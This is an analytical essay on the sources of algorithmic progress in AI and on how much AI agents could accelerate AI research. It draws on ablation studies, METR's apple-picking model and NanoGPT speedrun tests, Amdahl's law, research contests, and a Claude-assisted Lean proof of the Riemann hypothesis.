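In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped the modern components of a small transformer for older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than 2. Combining them with the switch from the LSTM, a common type of language model before the transformer, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so small improvements seem to overlap.

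That leaves most of the 20,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues think the rest depends on scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at modest performance to 29 at higher performance. They extended this trend to the amount of computing notable models used in 2023.

They also estimated the value of a change in how developers split computing power between model size and training data. Developers who followed a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues would have used too little data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the rule in 2022.

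| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The three gains multiply to roughly 3,360, and two changes account for 88% of that. This is the best quantitative evidence for the importance of rare ideas, but it rests on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that they project their results across about five orders of magnitude of computing. They also tested what happens if the transformer's advantage grows up to 25% faster or slower than they measured, and the two changes still made up most of the gain.

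Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that ideas matter more than routine work. The transformer was worth about 8 in a small experiment and 352 at full scale. It could reach the larger figure only because engineers built bigger clusters, kept long runs from failing and fixed what broke, which is the work Anthropic describes. The gain depended on the idea and the scaling together, so it can't be cleanly divided between them.

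The Chinchilla correction is also hard to classify. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to experiments on models that were too small, a parameter count that left some out, and a warm-up period of the same length for every run. Fixing it took a better set of training runs, which an agent that is good at sweeps could have carried out, but somebody had to suspect that the accepted rule was wrong.

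In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, ran experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do. They took one public dataset and one model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Newer data gave a 12.0x gain, and newer recipes gave 3.7x. Combining the newest data and recipe gave a gain of about 15x, well short of the 44x expected if the two gains multiplied.

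This result supports the view that progress comes from small steps. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were filtering copies of the whole web, sometimes with a program that predicts which pages will help a model. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different data and comparing the results.

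Agents would need a good score to compare results, though, and this study shows how much the choice of score matters. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse than the older Reddit dataset. They suspect that such text doesn't help much with questions in everyday English. An agent that chose data by this score would have thrown out material that a model needs for programming or law.

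Patel and Han think work on models helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, a benefit their small experiments couldn't measure. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Ho thinks data and scale-dependent ideas both play an important role, but that neither fully explains the speed of progress.

These estimates are mostly about pretraining. Patel and Han think many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning instead, and nobody has broken those gains down in the same way.

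### Why easy improvements run out

If small steps drive AI progress, agents that can take them cheaply should speed it up permanently. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR say they think the effect may be more like a series of jumps. They compare an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the trees.

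Suppose that agents can find a fraction λ of all the possible improvements to a system, while people can find any of them. A lab spends *x* on agents, which find improvements at rate *a*, and *y* on people, who find them at rate *h*. The fraction of improvements still waiting is

λ*e*^(−*ax* − *hy*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*hy*).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

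An agent might be able to reach only 40% of the improvements but find them ten times as fast as a person for the same money (*a* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 for each $1,000). With $1,000, the agent finds 25% of all the improvements and the person just under 10%. At about $5,100, they have found equal shares. With $10,000, the person has found 63%, while the agent has found practically all of its 40%, so spending another $10,000 on it would gain almost nothing. An agent that matches one researcher for a week therefore wouldn't match two researchers for a fortnight. The lab would do best to spend about the first $1,800 on the agent and the rest on people.

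METR (2026) tried to find the budget above which human work yields more improvement than AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Answers from two regular contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at $2,400. METR then ran six agents, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. People became the better investment at a budget between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Spending $3,000 on human work would have produced an improvement of a little over 1%.

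The apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks only about 70% of them would have met the contest's standards.

The estimate of human costs is uncertain. METR's agents also wasted a lot of computing on experiments, but METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have changed the result much. A more important limitation is that the agents worked alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

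Routine improvements can still be worth making. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left an agent to improve the training of a small model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which Karpathy had missed when he worked on the code himself. Together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%.

The model's weakest assumption over longer periods is that the robot's height stays fixed. Cunningham and Shetty accept that each new generation of agents reaches higher, and that in practice human discoveries also open up new work for agents. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, clear the lowest walls in a mountain range and then have to wait for the next big advance in models. Later that year, Claude helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

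### What Amdahl's law leaves out

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much the remaining slow work holds back the whole. If agents make a fraction *p* of a project *s* times as fast and leave the rest alone, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the project that agents speed up | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
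| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If half of a project is automated, even infinitely fast agents can only double its pace. The agents' speed matters much more when 99% is automated, because the pace can then increase up to 100-fold.

Both sides of the argument use this law. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that a hundredfold speedup of the automated parts might barely change the overall pace, but leaves open whether open-ended research is one of the steps that limit that pace. Anthropic has already seen the law's effect, as its engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

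In the formula, *p* is the share of the project's completion time that routine work takes up, which can be very different from its share of working hours. Using the share of hours as *p* can therefore give the wrong speedup. For example, if routine work takes up 90% of the hours and becomes ten times as fast, this method would give a speedup of 5.3 times for the lab, even if routine work accounts for much less of the completion time.

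Suppose a project takes 40 days, of which engineers work for ten and wait 30 for a training run. Nine of the ten working days are routine, so routine work takes up 90% of the engineers' working hours. However, *p*, its share of the whole project's time, is only 22.5%. If agents do the routine work ten times as fast, the project finishes just 1.25 times as fast.

Estimates of time saved can also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labor, because it would never have assigned anyone the job.

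Amdahl's law can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that a lab keeps the same mix of work. If a lab splits its time equally between two equally promising lines of research, and agents make one 30 times as fast but are useless for the other, the formula gives a speedup of 1.9. The lab could do much better by moving everyone to the faster line, at least until the easy improvements there ran out. This works only if one kind of work can replace the other, and running more hyperparameter sweeps, for example, can't replace deciding what a model is supposed to do.

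For these reasons, nobody can calculate a lab's speedup from how its staff spend their time. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and the question was about output, which may grow faster than progress.

### Breakthroughs that began as contest entries

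Some of the biggest ideas in AI were first shown to work on scored tasks, which both sides have so far mostly treated as a source of small improvements. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest to recognise what is in a photograph. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 with results on standard translation benchmarks.

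A more recent example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to test agents. In October 2024, a human contributor's work there led to Muon, a new optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Cunningham and Shetty report that it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers of much larger models then adopted it, including those of Kimi K2. (Two of the contest's AI-assisted entries gained about 1% each, by using a faster library call and by combining two operations on the chip.)

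A fixed metric doesn't prevent people from having deep ideas, and it can help them convince everyone else. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho argues that contests on these metrics are a large part of what drives machine learning. He thinks the field moves quickly because researchers share their data and code and compete on a common score. When somebody improves the score, others can run the winning code within minutes, change something and try to beat it.

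In Donoho's account, all three parts matter. Without shared code, contestants learn who won but can't build on the method, which he considers a weakness of the Netflix Prize. Without a challenge, a field has no agreed task to focus on. He also thinks other researchers have to examine the winning method and find it useful, because a set of random tweaks can win a close contest. Anthropic's agents had a small version of this arrangement, with a common score and a forum for their findings.

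On this view, even famous ideas are partly replaceable. Donoho believes that if AlexNet hadn't entered in 2012, another method could have won, attracted the same billions in investment and improved just as fast. He points out that contests had driven great improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech before deep learning arrived. He also cites later work in which a different kind of model matched AlexNet's performance.

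This is hard to judge because nobody can rerun the past decade with a different dominant architecture. Gundlach and colleagues' results are some evidence against it. Assuming their extrapolation holds, language models still built on LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much computing by 2023 to match transformers. Donoho could reply that LSTMs would also have improved with a decade of investment. Gundlach and colleagues admit that more thorough tuning might have narrowed the gap.

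But if Donoho is right, the people who set up the contests become more important. Before anyone could win the ImageNet challenge, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had to decide that computer vision needed a vast collection of labelled photographs, and then build it. That work would not have raised their score on any existing leaderboard. An agent with enough practice might have invented AlexNet in 2012, but it would have needed ImageNet to show that the idea worked.

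### A question from 1859

In November 2026, an AI system helped to answer one of the most important given questions, the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). This sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from what mathematicians expect.

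Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves exactly that statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

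The problem therefore had two main features of a scored task. Somebody else had chosen the question, and the answer could be tested automatically. The claim that agents can produce only minor results on questions they are given is now very hard to defend.

In other ways the task was unlike a Kaggle contest, where a slightly better model gets a slightly better score, because a proof either passes the final check or fails. Nearly every attempt would have earned zero, so the task would have been useless as practice on its own. Claude must have learned most of the relevant skill from other material.

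*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the proof, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from one prompt each. Riemann had supplied the final question, but somebody still had to decide which smaller questions might lead to an answer. It isn't clear how many of those decisions Claude made.

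A result can be important whether or not the researchers chose the question themselves. ImageNet and Muon were both important, though ImageNet's builders chose their own question and a contest set the goal for Muon. Many new questions lead nowhere, as do many small improvements on old ones. So critics can't assume that practice on given questions prepares an agent only for unimportant work. But the proof doesn't show that Claude could have come up with the Riemann hypothesis, or known that it would still matter 167 years later.

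AI research also has few questions like the hypothesis. Mathematicians had spent generations working out why it mattered, and they could state it precisely enough for a computer. A goal like "make the model more useful" has no such formal statement, so a lab has to turn it into something measurable. The proof gives little evidence about whether agents can do that.

### Ideas that lose on today's benchmarks

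Even a good metric can slow progress if it leads researchers to abandon an idea too early. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) compares such ideas to the small bones of the middle ear, which began as part of the jaw and became useful for hearing only much later. An idea can likewise become valuable for a purpose its inventors never had in mind, but only if researchers haven't abandoned it by then.

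Their best example is machine translation, the field that later produced the transformer. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997. Statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s because they scored better on the benchmarks of the time and had already benefited from years of tuning and software development. Neural systems caught up after computers, data and training methods improved. Something similar happened to neural networks in general around 2000, when many researchers left them for a rival method that scored better.

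The benchmarks may have been accurate in these cases. Neural translation was probably worse than the alternatives in 1997, and a company that needed a translation system would have been right to choose one of those. The mistake, if there was one, was using the same scores to decide which research should continue. Lotfi and colleagues also can't point to an idea that was permanently abandoned because of benchmarks, since all their examples eventually succeeded. They accept this, and compare their position to the case for protecting species before anyone knows which ones are essential.

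They agree with Donoho that contests have worked extremely well for making AI more capable. They worry mainly about goals such as safety, where people don't yet agree on what success means, so their argument is weaker against agents trying to make a model train faster.

Scale-dependent ideas are a problem even there. Gundlach and colleagues note that a change that looks modest in a small experiment may be very valuable in a large one, and some changes might hurt a small model but help a big one. Hugging Face's rule of rejecting any change that hurts a small model would discard the second kind. An agent that has practised on one GPU for a day at a time would probably learn the same rule. A lab could reduce this risk by testing a few of the rejected changes at a larger scale, but it couldn't test them all, and it couldn't tell from the small experiments which ones to pick.
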